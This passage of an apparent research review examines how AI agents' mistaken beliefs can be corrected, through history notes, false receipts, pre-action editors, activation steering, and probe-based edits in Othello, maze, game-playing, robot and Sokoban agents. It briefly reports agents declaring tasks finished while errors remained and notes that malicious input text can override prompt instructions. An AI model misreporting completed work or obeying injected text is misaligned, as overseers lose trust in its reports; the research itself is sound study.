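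EVU's benefit doesn't seem to come from extra reasoning. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek to reflect several times before acting, it wrote more than it did with EVU (153 tokens against 138) but succeeded less often (46.3% against 49.8%). With the 3-billion-parameter model, EVU reduced the total text per task by about a quarter because a short summary replaced most of the history. Summarising alone doesn't explain the results either. On ScienceWorld's unseen tasks, a method that compresses the history without the comparison step reached 64.9%, while EVU reached 70.8%. EVU adds no outside information, so it can't help with a missed observation.

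A written summary can also make an agent more efficient without helping it complete more tasks. In *Ego2World*, Cheng, Gong and colleagues (2026) built simulated kitchens from video recordings and compared agents that kept their record of where things were between activities with agents that lost it. Keeping the record cut requests to look around by 90% and raised the share of valid actions by 4.2 percentage points, but they detected no improvement in completed tasks. In one run, a vaguer observation overwrote the exact place where an object belonged, so even a record built from true observations can lose detail that the agent needs.

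### The same value in a note and in a false record

A true fact can do harm if it enters the agent's history in the wrong form. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied cases where someone edits the history after a mistake but leaves the mistake's effects in place. This can happen when software shortens a long history, repairs a failed step or hands a task to another model.

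Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly meal plan. They froze 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue each one from four versions of the history. The grid contained the wrong value in all four versions. They measured recovery, the share of the next few unfinished slots that hold the right value at the end. A slot with a wrong value counts as unfinished.

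| History | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Neutral note added | 50.6% |
| Truthful note added | 65.8% |
| Correct value recorded as the agent's own completed action | 43.7% |

The truthful note named the mistaken action, gave the correct value and warned that the wrong one was still in the grid. The neutral note was also a user message, with the same length and position, but it contained no information. It made no detectable difference, so the improvement came from the truthful note's content. For the last row, the experimenters rewrote the agent's earlier action and its confirmation so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value. They also padded the unedited history to the same length.

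Each edit has its own control, so the difference between their effects is

(65.8 − 50.6) − (43.7 − 50.1) = 21.6 percentage points

The falsified history lowered recovery. It should have raised recovery if the models were just copying a value they could read, because the unedited history shows the wrong value in the same place.

Pakhomov and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may use the history to work out what remains to be done and skip a slot that looks finished. This accounts for some of the loss, but with the false record, 2.3 points were lost at the slot it named and 4.1 at the others, and they can't explain the larger part. Alternatively, the source of the message may matter. The note came from the user, and some older models catch an error more readily in a user's words than in their own. The two edits also differ in position and in whether the wrong value stays visible.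 Isolating the effect of truth would also require testing a false note and a truthful rewriting of the agent's action.

A follow-up experiment gives some support to the map explanation. The history contained a false claim of success for one of two slots or for neither, and separately, one of the two or neither was repaired in the grid. The models did 4.6 points better on the remaining slots when the claim matched the repair, even though no version of the history gave the answers for those slots. But almost all of this difference came from the later of the two slots, and about 6% of the planned runs are missing.

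The effect of a correction depends on what the note contains. In a separate set of runs, a note with only the correct value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited history, and the full note raised it by 16.5. A note that identified which value was wrong but didn't give the correct one had no detectable effect. A warning that something is wrong may therefore do little for an agent that can't find the right answer on its own.

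The note also helped mostly with the fact it stated. Of the 15.2 points gained over the neutral note, 11.6 came from the slot it named. In the 47 frozen runs where the mistake lay outside the scored slots, the note raised GPT-5.5's score by 7.8 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 10.6, so a correct note about one thing may distract an agent from another.

This kind of disagreement between history and environment also occurs when no experimenter causes it. The frozen states came from a pool of 1,350 ordinary runs, and the agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of them. In 393 of those 1,074 runs (37%), the grid still held a wrong value that the agent's history showed as successfully entered.

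### A receipt that no longer matches the world

In their second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied the environment as well. AppWorld simulates everyday applications such as email, which an agent operates by writing code. The experimenters froze each run just after the agent had changed a database, for example by saving a draft. They gave the agent a receipt that reported either success or failure, and independently kept the change or removed it. Whole-task success, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, was as follows:

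| Receipt | Change absent from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The success receipt lowered task success by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true, so the effect of the same text differed by 27 points depending on the state of the database. Of eight models from four companies, six showed a clearly positive difference and a seventh showed a less certain one. No difference was detectable in the eighth, GPT-4o mini, which repeated the step more than half the time in every condition.

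The models must often have found out the true state for themselves, because after a success receipt they repeated the step in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in 10% when it was there. But a false failure receipt could cause new damage. In tasks where the step added a record, Claude Sonnet 5 added a second copy in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt and in 4% after a true success receipt.

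The size of the effect in other settings is uncertain. The receipts differed in content as well as in truth, since only the failure receipt included a statement that no data had changed. A similar experiment on the meal-plan grids found a difference of only 3.9 points. The researchers also checked 72 database changes reported as successful in ordinary AppWorld runs, and all had taken effect, so they had to create the disagreement themselves on this benchmark.

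A text correction carries the same risk once the fact it states is no longer true, so an operator who adds one needs a way to withdraw or date it. The results also favour adding a truthful note beside an old mistake over rewriting the history to remove the mistake.

### Revising the agent's words before it acts

Rewriting an agent's action before it is carried out, rather than afterwards, keeps the history accurate. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a second model to check what an agent is about to do. It reads the task, the history and the agent's proposed reasoning and action, then labels the proposal critical if it is necessary for the solution, exploratory if it reduces uncertainty, or noisy if it repeats earlier work or leads in a wrong direction. The model replaces the reasoning and action only in noisy proposals. The agent's software then carries out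 the final action and adds it to the history with its real result.

The method targets what Sun and colleagues call task-state contamination, in which an unsupported assumption or outdated plan stays in the history and misleads later decisions. The second model has no information that the agent lacks, so it can correct the agent for neglecting an observation but can't supply one the agent never made.

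They trained it from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters, on agent runs in web search, command-line work and software engineering. Its labels scored 70.5% on 3,000 test decisions, compared with 59.9% for the best general-purpose model they tried. The score, macro-F1, gives the three labels equal weight. Across six benchmarks, the method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 28.5% to 41.8%, a 9-billion-parameter agent from 34.5% to 44.1%, and an agent built on the same 35-billion-parameter model from 42.2% to 48.8%. The method also beat having another model choose the best of three proposed actions or three complete runs.

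Part of the smaller agents' improvement may come from having a larger model make some of their decisions. The 35-billion-parameter agent is a fairer test because its editor is the same size. Training the editor still mattered there, since scores fell on two of three benchmarks when an untrained copy of the agent did the editing. With Qwen3.5-Plus, a stronger agent, the trained editor raised the score on one web-search benchmark from 44.1% to 52.7% but helped little elsewhere, so the editor may need to improve as the agents it corrects improve.

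Sun and colleagues also tried weaker interventions on the 35-billion-parameter agent, including a written hint:

| Intervention | Web search (BrowseComp) | Command line (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | Building software (Doc2Repo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% | 37.1% | 42.8% |
| Ask the agent to try again | 36.2% | 40.4% | 42.8% |
| Give the agent a written hint | 41.8% | 39.3% | 43.2% |
| Replace only the reasoning | 41.8% | 40.8% | 46.9% |
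| Replace only the action | 45.8% | 39.7% | 45.9% |
| Replace both, at random moments | 44.1% | 40.8% | 43.9% |
| Replace both, when the proposal is noisy | 48.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% |

The hint is the closest of these to a text correction, and it added at most 2.2 points. This weakens the claim that telling an agent is enough, since an agent can read good advice and still write much the same plan. Replacing both parts worked far better, but the second model then picks the action, which gives up the main advantage of correcting a belief. Still, the hint gave advice on how to reason rather than a new fact from outside, so a plain statement of a missing fact might do better.

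### Prompts and steering as shifts in one belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that text and internal edits (steering) both change how strongly a model believes in the same hidden concept. In their account, text supplies evidence for the concept, while steering changes the probability the model assigns to it before any evidence arrives.

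The argument starts from Bayes' rule. If the odds of a concept are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, then

log odds after the text = log odds before the text + weight of the evidence

Suppose the model represents the concept as a direction d in its activations, and its log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations extend along d. Adding m times d then raises the log odds by the same amount whatever the input, just as a change in the starting odds would. For a prompt with N examples of the concept, the complete model is

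log odds = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering, and a is the effect of one unit of steering. The last term is the evidence from the examples, and γ sets its overall weight. If α is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less evidence than the one before. The probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

This formula predicts that the two interventions add up in log odds, so their combined effect on probability can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, let b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The probability starts at 1.8%. Four examples or one unit of steering would each add 2 to the log odds, raising the probability to 12%. Together they raise it to 50%.

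The point at which the model becomes more likely than not to adopt the concept is

N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

In this case, reaching that point takes 16 examples without steering and four with one unit of steering. Near that point, a small change in the number of examples or the amount of steering can abruptly switch the model's behaviour.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on personas, such as narcissism or the belief that life has no meaning. They gave a model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers, steered it at different strengths, and asked whether it would say a given statement. They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona, then predicted the results at strengths they had left out of the fit. The average correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and almost the same for two other models of similar size.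 The formula also predicted the crossover points, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Most of the omitted strengths lay between others used in the fit, so any smooth curve of roughly the right shape would have predicted them fairly well. The fits also used averages over 100 prompts, so they don't show how an individual prompt behaves. It is stronger evidence that four constants fit 725 combinations of steering and prompt length. At high strengths the formula failed, and the models' answers approached chance. Another model hardly responded to steering.

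A persona is also different from a fact about the surroundings, and nobody has shown that "a car is near" follows the same formula. If it does, belief inertia may occur because the evidence is too weak to overcome strong starting odds. For the controller that put the chance of a car at 0.1%, the log odds start at −6.9 and a report of "car" adds only 2.9. Two more independent reports would raise the probability to about 85%. Steering that added 5.5 to the log odds would raise it to 82% after a single report, but stronger steering could cause false alarms on empty roads. Steering also shifts the odds in every scene until someone turns it off, while the text only has to be true of the current scene.

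The account treats steering as the same push for every input, but prompts don't change activations so evenly. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations on the same reply with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some word-pieces and barely at others. They then trained a form of steering to copy this pattern:

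h̃ = h + α max(0, w·h + c) v

The direction v stays fixed, but the learned weights w and constant c adjust the strength of the push at each token based on the current activations h. This method did better than earlier steering methods on three benchmarks and compared well with prompting on two of them.

Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that steering may be preferable even where a prompt works equally well, because malicious text in the input can override an instruction in the prompt, and steering may be harder to attack this way. Their method still depends on prompts, because it learns from replies that a model wrote when given a written instruction. They also trained it on traits such as flattery, which can hold for a whole conversation. To use it for "there is a knife on the table", someone would first have to write that sentence and then train on its effects, whereas the agent could read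 the sentence as soon as it was written.

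## Does the agent act on the state that a probe reads?

Editing an agent's internal belief can correct its behaviour only if the agent uses that belief to choose its actions. Researchers disagree about how often agents do. In small networks trained on a single game, editing the encoded position changes the network's moves almost exactly as it should. In language-model agents and robots, a probe can often read the right facts even when the agent's actions don't fit them, and edits tend to have weaker effects.

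### An Othello board that the network never saw

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing a disc of their own colour, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of who owns each disc.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares. The network learned to predict legal next moves without receiving the rules or a picture of the board. Its most probable move was illegal in 0.01% of positions. Memorising games can't explain this, because a copy trained without games from one of the four possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

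To test whether the network kept track of the board, probes were trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can recognise more complicated patterns, misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the seventh of the network's eight layers, compared with 26% on an untrained network.

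The researchers then edited the activations to change the colour of one disc, using the nonlinear probe and the same kind of gradient edit that Tucker and colleagues used on their agents. They made the edit at the latest move in the list, in every layer from the fourth onwards. In an example they show, the layer after a single edit restored the disc's original colour, and the change lasted only when they repeated the edit. The later layers still had access to the unedited activations for earlier moves, which were probably enough to recompute the old board.

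The test takes the network's N most probable moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counts the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. For example, if four moves are legal and the network's top four include only three of them, that counts as two errors. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the edited board before the edits and 0.12 after. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. None of these boards appeared in training, so the network must have computed the legal moves from the edited board.

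### Mine and yours instead of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes the board more simply than the linear probes' poor results had suggested. It records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether the disc is black or white. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, up from 75%.

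A small example shows why the earlier probes failed. Suppose one activation is +1 when a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, while a white disc gives the reverse. Both average to 0, so a linear probe for "black" can't distinguish them. A nonlinear probe can recover the colour by combining the activation with information about whose turn it is.

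With the right terms, a single vector addition in each layer could replace the gradient edit. Nanda and colleagues added the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" and counted errors as before:

| Change to the encoded board | No edit | Gradient edit with a nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Empty a square | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

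An edit can therefore fail because it uses the wrong terms, even when the network has the information and uses it. Adding a fixed "black" direction to Othello-GPT should fail, since the same direction would have to represent "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next. This is an inference from the encoding. In the experiments, a linear probe for black and white failed, but a gradient edit in those terms worked because its direction can change with the turn. Similarly, the car controller might encode "the gap is too small to enter" instead of "there is a car in the square ahead", so using a linear probe to write the latter might have no effect.

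Even Othello-GPT doesn't always need its encoded board to choose legal moves. For each position, Nanda and colleagues found the earliest layer at which a probe could read every square correctly, and the earliest at which the network's top-ranked moves were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The network may have a shortcut for late positions, where few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. But editing the board in these later positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. An agent that can choose actions without the encoded state can apparently still respond when someone edits that state.

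Yuan and Søgaard (2025) re-examined the question in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* with seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board and that their learned features were similar. This is good evidence that different networks encode the same state, but weaker evidence that they act on it. The main evidence for that is still the edits.

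### Moving the goal and opening walls in mazes

Othello-GPT predicts moves but never acts in an environment. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) studied a network that, given an image of a maze, moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. They found eleven channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the image, that track where the cheese is. They could send the mouse towards places with no cheese by changing these channels, without specifying any of its moves.

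Their control was only partial. The network encoded the cheese's location in several places, the same kind of redundancy that led Tucker and colleagues to use dropout probes. The mouse had also learned to head for the top right corner as well as for the cheese, because the cheese had always been near that corner in training. Even a perfect edit of the cheese's position would still have left the mouse with a reason to go elsewhere.

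Correcting an agent's internal picture can mean adding something the agent missed or removing something that isn't in the environment. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that solve mazes. They isolated features that represent connections between neighbouring cells, and found these features easier to activate than to suppress. One possible reason is that suppressing a fact requires removing every copy of it, while adding a fact may require only one copy that later layers read. Emptying a square in Othello counts as an addition, because the edit adds a direction that represents "empty".

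If the pattern holds for other agents, adding a missed car to a controller's internal picture should be easier than making the controller disregard a car it wrongly detects. The image-caption results are partly consistent with this, since ProjectAway could rarely delete objects that were in the image, although it deleted most hallucinated ones.

### Language models that play worse than they could

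The evidence is more mixed for large language models. Sobotka and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in three kinds of games where each player lacks some information. In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between actions A and B, knowing the payoffs but not the opponent's strategy. In the poker game, each of three players gets one private card from a 20-card deck. In The Chameleon, every player except one knows a secret word. All players give one-word clues and use them to try to identify the player who doesn't know the word.

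Probes reading the models' activations identified four of the five hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon. The researchers could not train an ordinary probe for it, so they measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word.

To test whether the models used these beliefs, the researchers added the probe's weights to the activations as a steering direction. In poker, for example, they pushed the activations towards "the opponent has a high card". They compared the model's play under steering with its play when the opponent really has such a card and bets accordingly. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which for two actions is the difference in the probability of either one. Suppose a model bets 30% of the time without steering, 25% with it, and 10%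 when the opponent really has a high card. Steering has reduced the distance from 0.20 to 0.15, so the trial counts as a success.

The score is the share of trials in which steering moved play closer to the target, and chance is 50%. Steering succeeded in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, but in only about half when gpt-oss-20B played poker. The score is generous, because a tiny move toward the target counts as much as a complete change. The researchers chose the best of five steering strengths on separate trials, so a badly chosen strength doesn't explain the weak results.

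The Chameleon results were also at chance, but they are weak evidence. The steering vector came from the comparison with candidate words, which had already done badly at identifying the secret word, so the vector was unlikely to change the agent's belief about it.

### What the unused belief was worth

Their most striking result involves no edit at all. If b(a′) is the probability that the opponent will play a′, as read by the probe, and u(a, a′) is the payoff for answering it with a, the best response is the action a that maximises

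Σ b(a′) u(a, a′)

Suppose action A gives a reward of 8 if the opponent plays A and 2 if the opponent plays B, while action B gives 4 and 6 in the same cases. If a model believes there is a 70% chance that the opponent will play A, its expected reward is 6.2 for A and 4.6 for B. If it plays A only 60% of the time, its expected reward is 5.56, and it would gain 0.64 by acting on its belief and always playing A.

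Sobotka and colleagues made this calculation for 1,000 matrix games per model, scoring each choice against the opponent's true strategy. Acting on the decoded belief would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1, it would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent. The model's actual play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

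These figures show that the models played badly, but they overstate how much of the problem was an unused belief. The researchers drew the payoffs independently at random, so the chance that A has the higher payoff against both of the opponent's actions is ½ × ½ = ¼, and the same is true of B. In half of the games, one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player needs no belief about the opponent to find it. The example in the paper is one of these games: B yields 9.6 or 7.9, and A yields 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better belief about the opponent would not help it.

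Part of the failure came from a simple preference for the letter A. Llama 3.1 often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but the probability was lower and varied widely when it was labeled B. The model still preferred A when the experimenters listed B first.

Sobotka and colleagues also wrote the probe's reading of each model's belief into the prompt. This changed the models' actions much more than leaving the belief in the activations did, and it partly corrected their preference for the letter A, but it did not reliably raise payoffs. A model can therefore receive a good estimate in plain words and still choose badly, which is a problem for text corrections as well as internal edits.

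Stronger models do better. Outsiders can't read GPT-5.4 mini's activations, so the researchers used its stated beliefs instead. Acting on those beliefs would have raised its payoff in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference for particular letters. Newer models have surpassed all of these, so we probably can't infer much from the 95% figure about how the best current agents play games this simple.

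The beliefs also became less reliable as the games went on. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and another plays it 63% of the time. Seeing an A should raise the log odds of the second type by log(0.63 / 0.28), or about 0.81. Early in a game, the belief that a probe read from Llama 3.1 changed by about the right amount. Later it changed too little, so the model increasingly underweighted new observations. When an agent runs for a long time, a person may therefore have to correct the belief as well as get the agent to act on it.

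### A map that the agent may not need

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text at every step, so it didn't miss any observations. A nonlinear probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares from the activations, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The decoded map showed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it captured the walls poorly.

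The researchers then checked whether the agent's moves were optimal on this decoded map. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% were, and 57.9% of the moves that were suboptimal on the real grid were optimal on the decoded one. We would expect this if errors in the map caused errors in the moves. But some of the agreement must be chance, because the agent has only four moves and two of them are often optimal in open areas. More of the moves were also optimal on the real grid, about 87%, than on the decoded map.

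Arghal and colleagues suggest that the decoded map did worse because they reduced each blurred location to a single square. When they allowed several possible locations for the agent and the goal, the decoded map accounted for more moves than the real grid. But allowing more locations also makes more moves count as optimal, so the improvement is weak evidence that the agent used the map.

They also tried to change the moves directly. They took activations from a run in which the agent or the goal was on a different square and copied them into the current run, a technique called activation patching. Patching one layer had no effect at the positions where the probes had read the map. The moves changed only when they patched all layers at once at the words describing the grid or at the position just before the agent's answer.

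Neither successful patch isolates the belief. One replaces every layer's activations for the grid description, which is almost the same as showing the model a different grid. The other replaces every layer's activations just before the answer, which is close to replacing the decision. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary.

The agent may have relied little on the map by the time it acted. After it had reasoned in writing, the accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60%, while the share of next moves that a probe could predict rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The agent may have drawn the relevant facts from its written reasoning instead. This would fit the other grid-world study described above, in which the agent's action followed transplanted reasoning much more closely than it followed edits to the activations.

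### Robots that repeat a recorded movement

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) looked for the same fault in robot models. They recorded the activations of π0.5's action expert while the robot did one task, then wrote them into the expert's last two layers at every step while the robot faced a different task. In simulation, the robot's movements followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random vectors of the same size had no such effect.

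They repeated the experiment on a physical arm that either stacked blocks or put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to move the toy, writing in activations recorded during the blocks task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 attempts. The reverse worked in 18 of 26 attempts. They then moved the target object by 10–15 cm. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to where the object had been during the recording, even though its camera showed the object somewhere else.

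Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert runs movement programs tied to fixed positions, and that this explains why robots fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The injected activations came from the very end of the network, where we would expect a plan of movement, and they overwrote the camera's contribution there. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position. The same injection had less effect on two other models, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, whose movements followed the recorded task in only 52% and 57% of cases.

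In the researchers' experiments, probes identify the kind of prompt, such as a correct, empty or negated instruction, with over 99% accuracy. The researchers describe this as decoding the model's "grounding", and also argue from it that perception is intact and the fault lies in the action pathway. But the accuracy shows only that the instruction reached the late layers. The fault could still be in perception, because the probes didn't test whether the model represented where the objects were.

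The probes do reveal a belief-action gap for instructions. When the experimenters told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. It relied more on the instruction when the scene allowed several tasks. With an empty prompt, its success rate fell from about 93% to 6% in those scenes, and from 91% to 32% in scenes where the objects mostly indicated the task. Information can therefore be readable from an agent's activations but affect its actions only when other cues don't determine what to do.

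### A poor edit or an unused belief

An edit may fail because the experimenters changed the wrong direction. A probe finds a direction in the network's activations that predicts a fact, but that direction may be only a small part of what the policy uses. Some directions found by probing Sokoban-playing networks predict behaviour without controlling it, and researchers who steered robots towards success had to find out by trial whether to add or subtract the direction.

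The best evidence for this reply comes from another experiment by Grant and colleagues. They replaced a robot's instruction with meaningless filler words, in scenes with several possible tasks, and tried to restore the goal by editing the part of the model that processes images and language. One method added the same direction at every word of the filler. Another added a different change at each word. The share of attempts in which the robot completed the intended task was as follows:

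| Model | Filler, no edit | Same direction at every word | Different change at each word | True instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 75% | – | 93% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 0% | 52% | 92% |
| X-VLA | 2% | – | 56% | 96% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | – | 93% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | – | 27% | 100% |

Random changes of the same size gave results close to those without an edit. For SmolVLA, testing only the single direction would have suggested that the model ignores the goal in its activations. Edits to π0.5 worked at layers 2 and 5, after a pilot study had failed at layers 9 and 13, so a failed edit at one layer is weak evidence that the policy doesn't use the information.

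The experiment is limited evidence about beliefs, because the edit changed a goal rather than a fact about the surroundings, and the filler words did not contradict it. The car controller with a covered sensor is a harder case, because its input shows an empty road, which would contradict the edit.

Sceptics reply that the agent chooses its actions without using the belief that the probe reads. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' variants, the prompt described two types of opponent by their payoffs, and the model had to work out how each type would play. The probes identified the opponent's type less accurately than in an easier variant, where the prompt gave each type's strategy. Yet Llama 3.1 chose the best response more often, in 94% of cases. It may have chosen its action directly from the past moves and the payoffs, without identifying the type. But the prompts also differed in how much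 other information they contained, so this explanation is a guess.

The assistants that Zavattari and colleagues studied are a clearer case, since they responded to edits of the decision but not of the belief. Even there, a better edit of the belief might have worked.

Sobotka and colleagues argue that which of the two explanations is correct matters less than it seems. The accurate belief is present where the model selects its action, in a linear form that every later part of the network could use. If the policy relies on another representation and plays worse as a result, it has still failed to act on available information. Their payoff comparison also does not depend on the direction used in a steering experiment.

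This is a good defence of the claim that the gap exists, but it doesn't help someone who wants to close it. If the edit was poor, they should try other layers, other terms or a nonlinear probe. If the policy bypasses the belief, editing the belief won't work, and they have to change the decision directly or retrain the later layers, as Laguna and colleagues did with their X-ray classifier.

An experiment on the car controller could help tell these cases apart. The experimenters would show the controller a car that its sensor detects, so that it stops, and then edit its activations until every probe in every layer reads "no car". If the controller drives on, its decision depends on something the edit changed. If it still stops, information about the car is reaching the decision by a route the probes don't cover. The experimenters could then search for that route, which may be another copy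 of the belief or a direct link from the sensor reading to the brakes.

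## Does the edit hold, and what else does it change?

An edit can affect an agent's decision and still fail as a correction. Later processing may undo it, as when one layer of Othello-GPT restored a disc's original colour. The edit may also conflict with the agent's other activations or cause unintended changes in behaviour. Some of the best evidence on how long edits last comes from networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban, because a level takes dozens of moves and the network carries its activations from one move to the next.

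### Routes inside a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets, usually four of each. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

The network in these studies is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a type of recurrent network. Each of its three layers stores a separate list of activations for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, updating each list from its earlier contents, the neighbouring squares and the current view of the level. It has no built-in planning procedure and learned to play from rewards alone.

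In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues trained two linear probes on the activations at each square. One predicts how the player will next step onto the square, and the other which way the player will next push a box off it. Either can predict "never". Across the grid, the predictions trace out routes.

Edits made with these probes change the network's planned moves, not its representation of where things are. The network receives the whole level as input, so it has no missed observation to correct. The results are good evidence about whether edits last, but only indirect evidence about whether they can correct for what an agent failed to perceive.

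### Sending the player the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and 25 in which it can push one box to its target by a short or a long route. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. The unedited network takes the short route.

To change this, the experimenters added the probe's "never" direction to every square of the short route at every step. They also added a direction of movement to the first square of the long route until the player or box had left by it. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route. The control used random directions of similar length.

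| Layer edited | Player's path | Player's path, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and some random directions did far better than others. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the player the other way. The box edits in the third layer are the clearest evidence that an edit's content matters, because random directions rarely worked there.

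Edits that were too weak barely changed the plan, and the researchers think those that were too strong failed because they produced off-distribution activations. Editing two or three squares of the long route instead of one helped when the edits were weak but did harm when they were strong.

### Levels that the network never solved

Those edits made a competent player take a worse route. In another experiment, Bush and colleagues tried to correct a player's mistake. They built 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto the target next to it permanently blocks the corridor. The unedited network solved none of these levels.

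The experimenters added a plan for the player to step into the corridor, a plan to push the first box out of the way, or both. They repeated the edit on every pass through the network until the player moved the first box. When they chose a suitable layer and strength for the edit, the network solved levels it had always failed. In the second layer, editing the player's path was highly successful, while editing the box's route did no better than a random edit. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the player edit.

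These edits only had to last until the first box was out of the way. By then the level itself had changed, and the network could continue from there. The car controller is harder to correct because its edit has to hold for as long as the other car is at the junction.

The network also solved the vast majority of these levels without any edit when the experimenters made it stand still for a few steps first. It used the extra passes to improve its plan. When an agent has the facts but hasn't finished working out what to do, giving it more computation is easier than making an edit, since nobody needs to know the right move.

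### What happens when the editing stops

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested edits on standard hard levels with their own copy of the network. They used the smallest linear edit that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a target value, and set the scores for the other directions to zero. They measured how often the network followed an edit, averaged over the alternatives to its original plan, and how often at least one of those alternatives worked.

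| What the probe predicts | Average over alternatives | At least one alternative works |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The researchers introduced the second measure because the network seemed to reject pushes that would obviously trap a box, such as pushing it against a wall when its target was elsewhere. Such resistance would be useful, since the network would be checking the edit against the level. But the higher figures don't show that this is the reason, because three independent attempts that each work 49.3% of the time would produce at least one success in 87% of cases, more than the 82.5% observed. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other probes, almost exactly the observed rates.

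The edits often failed to last. The experimenters could hold the network to one of two equally good plans, but if they imposed a worse plan and then stopped editing, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. This is reassuring when the network has the right information and the person is wrong, but it works against the correction when the network is missing a fact. If mud on a car's sensor keeps making the road look empty, any replanning would start from the error that the person was trying to fix.

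Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues suggest that the network replans, and sometimes counteracts an edit, because they edited only the square where the box, target or player currently was. Suppose the network plans to push a box right across three squares. If an edit changes the first square to "up", the next two still hold "right" and the squares above hold "never", so most of the activations still describe the old route.

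Bush and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They edited every square of the short route as well as the start of the long one, and success fell, especially for the player's path, when they left out the short-route edits. But their levels were also much simpler, so the number of edited squares may not explain the whole difference between the studies.

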